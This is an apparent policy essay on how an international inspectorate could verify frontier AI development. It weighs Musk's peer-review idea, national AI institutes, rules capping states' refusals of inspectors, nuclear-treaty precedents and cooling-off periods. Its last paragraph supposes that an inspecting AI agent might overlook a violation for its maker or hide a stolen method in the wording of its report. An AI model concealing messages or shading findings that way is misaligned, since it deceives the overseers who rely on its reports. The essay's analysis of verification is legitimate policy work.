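Elon Musk wants AI companies to do the inspecting. In July he suggested that leading developers hold a call about safety every few weeks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). By September he was proposing that top American and Chinese firms evaluate one another's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*).

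李 reports in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* that Musk proposed having each company let competitors run their own safety tests on its model through an ordinary software interface. Musk said that nobody needed to convene the United Nations first, and that a reviewer's attempts to copy the model would show up in logs. The scheme would be voluntary, so a company could presumably keep out a reviewer it disliked.

Musk's plan protects trade secrets better than Whole-Lab Inspection because a reviewer who sees only a model's answers learns little about how it was made. But questions alone might not settle the virus example. The logs offer limited protection, since a thorough safety test and an attempt to collect training material can both involve many thousands of questions. Reviewers would also have an interest in delaying a competitor's release. Curi reports that some people think competition makes the plan unlikely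 to happen.

National AI institutes have less commercial interest in the result. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that these institutes build the technical capacity for verification together, and that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Each institute would presumably send its own staff. But without a treaty or law, an institute can test a foreign model only on terms the developer accepts. For example, Singapore's institute tested a Google model in August with Google's permission.

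| Proposal | Who picks the inspectors | Who may refuse one | What they may see | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, permission for training runs | The technical body, the United States and China | No rule | All training code and data, under supervision | Inspectors remove no data, but both governments receive what the technical body learns |
| MIRI draft, challenge inspections | The technical body keeps the lists | The inspected and the requesting country | A suspected site, within 24 hours | Inspectors pass on only what is relevant, but both governments receive the results |
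| Whole-Lab Inspection | The United States and China | Not addressed | Code, logs, messages, hardware and staff | Not addressed |
| Musk's peer review | Competing companies | Presumably the developer, since the scheme is voluntary | The model's answers | Audits of the logs to catch copying |

### Four rules on refusal

Suppose an international inspectorate employs 120 people. Most of them count chips, check seals or read electricity meters. Twelve understand how developers train frontier models, and each team that examines training records needs two of these specialists, so the inspectorate can field six such teams.

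If a country refuses eight inspectors, all of them specialists, it rejects about 7 per cent of the staff and can truthfully say that it still accepts 112 people, much as Iran pointed to its long list of accepted inspectors after the 2023 withdrawals. But only four specialists remain, enough for two teams. If each inspection occupies a team for four weeks, the 20 challenge inspections in MIRI's draft would take 80 team-weeks a year. Two teams working 46 weeks each have 92 team-weeks, which leaves only 12 for all other work.

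Different rules would let the country do different amounts of damage.

| Rule | The most the country could do | Specialists left | Teams left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited veto | Refuse all 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals capped at 5 per cent of all staff | Refuse six | 6 | 3 |
| Refusals capped at a quarter of each speciality | Refuse three | 9 | 4 |
| Acceptance unless the country refuses by a deadline | Refuse all 12 in time | 0 | 0 |
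| No refusal once an urgent inspection begins | Refuse all 12 beforehand | 0 | 0 |

An unlimited veto over inspectors is the easiest rule for governments to accept, and the IAEA has worked under one for more than fifty years. But IAEA inspectors are easier to replace than the specialists in this example.

A cap on refusals protects the number of inspection teams only if it counts specialists separately from other staff. Refusing six of the 12 specialists would halve the number of teams, even though six people are only 5% of a staff of 120. The cap also has to cover all refusals in force. If it limited only new refusals, to three a year, a government could remove all 12 specialists in four years.

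The main objection to a cap on refusals is that a country might have good reason to refuse more people than the cap allows. If a rival placed four intelligence officers among the specialists, a country with three refusals would have to admit one of them. A rival might do this deliberately to use up the refusals. The treaty could let the country take further cases to a small panel that hears secret evidence, though a government may not want to show its evidence to any panel. The country could also give an inspector it cannot refuse only managed access, and accept that she may report the question as unresolved.

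A deadline only stops a government from blocking an inspector by staying silent. One that answers promptly can still refuse everyone.

A treaty could ban countries from refusing inspectors during urgent inspections. As under the chemical weapons rules, the ban would protect the team that the inspectorate has just named, but it would not reverse refusals made months earlier. The treaty could suspend those earlier refusals too, but few governments would open their most valuable laboratory within 24 hours to someone they had already rejected as a spy. Someone also has to decide which inspections are urgent, and in MIRI's draft the inspected superpower would take part in that decision.

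The best arrangement is probably to cap refusals in each speciality, set a deadline for them, and bar new ones once the inspectorate has announced an inspection. In the example, the country could still exclude three specialists without explaining itself, and four teams would remain. Some governments would reject even that, though they might accept it more readily if the inspectors they feared most could read sensitive records only on the host's premises.

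### A state's veto and a developer's

A government may be unable to disclose its reason for refusing an inspector, such as a warning from an informant. Because it is a party to the treaty, other governments can also hold it to account if it refuses too many inspectors. This is a decent case for letting states refuse a few people without giving reasons.

Developers, by contrast, usually object to an inspector's conflicts of interest, such as a job application to a competitor, shares in one or recent work advising one. A company can normally document such a conflict, so it needs a fair hearing more than a veto. The European rules provide something like that hearing, although requiring the company to prove its case "manifestly and unequivocally" seems too strict for conflicts of interest. An international inspectorate could replace an inspector if a conflict were merely likely, because doing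 so would do less harm than a leak, at least while enough other specialists are available.

A developer that could veto inspectors would also be choosing who judged its safety claims. It would know which inspectors had found flaws in its models, and it would have a reason to reject them because it loses money when a release is delayed.

A company that cannot veto an inspector can ask its government to do so, and a government that wants its companies to win the AI race has good reason to agree. If the government never has to give reasons, outsiders won't know whether the refusal was the company's idea. Capping the number of refusals also helps here, because a government with only three would be less likely to use one on an inspector who had merely embarrassed a company.

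### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Choussat and Khoja argue that American and Chinese inspectors can check work logs, since Russian and American inspectors could count each other's warheads. But a work log may contain a method that a rival wants, whereas an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an awkward precedent for inspecting AI models because its monitoring of former missile plants did not let inspectors go inside. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors monitored the plants for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that came out. The equivalent at a data centre would be to measure electricity, heat and network traffic from the fence, which gives some clues but can't show what the chips are computing.

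Inspectors at a uranium centrifuge plant never need to see a rotor, but they would have to read an AI developer's code, which is itself a trade secret, to check that a training run uses only approved techniques. METR faced a similar problem at Anthropic.

An international agreement could be based on quantities that inspectors can count, such as the arithmetic operations used to train a model. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can estimate the largest training run they could have carried out, without reading any code.

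However, the number of operations becomes a weaker guide to a model's capability each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that once took 27 times as many, so a fixed limit would gradually become ineffective. The treaty could keep lowering the limit, but it would then apply to ever smaller groups of chips, which are easier to hide. Or it could restrict research into better methods, as MIRI's draft does, but inspectors would then have to read researchers' work again.

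Qualified inspectors are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. They quote the head of one Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Almost everyone in that group has worked for a company that an inspectorate would examine or for one of its competitors. The IAEA, by contrast, can recruit nuclear engineers from almost anywhere, because its inspectors do not need to know how to design the most advanced centrifuges.

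Suppose five of the 12 specialists in the example are American, four are Chinese and three come from elsewhere, and China requests an urgent inspection of an American developer. Under the chemical weapons rules, nationals of the accusing and accused countries could not take part, which would leave three specialists. The United States could then prevent the inspection by refusing two of them. To stop this, a cap of a quarter on refusals would have to apply to the specialists eligible for that inspection. A quarter of three is less than one, so the United States could refuse none of them.

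Finally, the IAEA could return the papers from Fordow, but an inspector who had understood a new training method could not return that knowledge. The same is true of a centrifuge design, but a country needs factories and probably years to turn a stolen rotor design into enriched uranium, while a developer that already has the chips might use a stolen training method the same week.

### What could limit the damage

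Inspectors remember what they see, so they are usually subject to a cooling-off period before they can work in the industry. If an inspector works for three years and then stays out of the industry for one on full pay, the inspectorate spends a third more on her salary, which is little compared with the cost of a leak. A year may also protect more in AI than in the nuclear industry, because AI methods become outdated quickly. By the estimate above, a company using year-old methods would need about three times as much computing power as one using current methods.

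A one-year cooling-off period for inspectors would not fully protect a developer's secrets, because some ideas stay useful for longer than a year. The period also restricts only where an inspector works, so it can't stop her from telling her own government what she saw as soon as she gets home. It would also put off good candidates, who might not want to leave a fast-moving field for a year.

Mixed teams are meant to make that kind of leak harder. If a team includes an American, a Chinese and a third-country inspector, each can watch the others, and none can quietly soften a finding. Each government also has an inspector it trusts. But the rival's inspector also sees the host's secrets, which is what the host feared.

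The treaty could divide the work so that only third-country specialists read the code. The American and Chinese members would see the conclusions and could question the specialists about them. The chemical weapons rules similarly distinguish inspectors from the observer sent by the accusing country. This division of work would depend on both powers trusting the third-country specialists, of whom there are currently very few.

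A permanent international staff could supply more specialists. The inspectorate would hire people early in their careers, train them on models whose weights are public, pay them itself and forbid them to take instructions from any government. Nine more specialists from outside the United States and China would raise the number available in the example from three to 12. UNMOVIC employed its staff on similar terms after its predecessor, UNSCOM, had trouble with experts lent by governments.

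The main weakness of an independent inspectorate would be its inspectors' skills. Someone who left a frontier developer three years ago, or never worked at one, may not recognise what current engineers are doing. Inspectors would learn on the job, but each inspection would also make them more valuable to companies, so the inspectorate would need to pay far more than international organisations usually do. Their independence would also achieve little under a rule like the one in MIRI's draft, which would send whatever they reported to both governments.

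AI agents might eventually do some of the reading. Choussat and Khoja suggest them mainly as a way to get through large archives, but they could also help protect proprietary details. Human inspectors would remember what they read, whereas the two sides could run an agent on a sealed machine at the developer's site, then delete it along with everything it had learned and keep only its findings. They would first have to agree on which agent to trust. One built by the inspected company might overlook a violation, and one built by its rival might hide a stolen method in the wording of its report.
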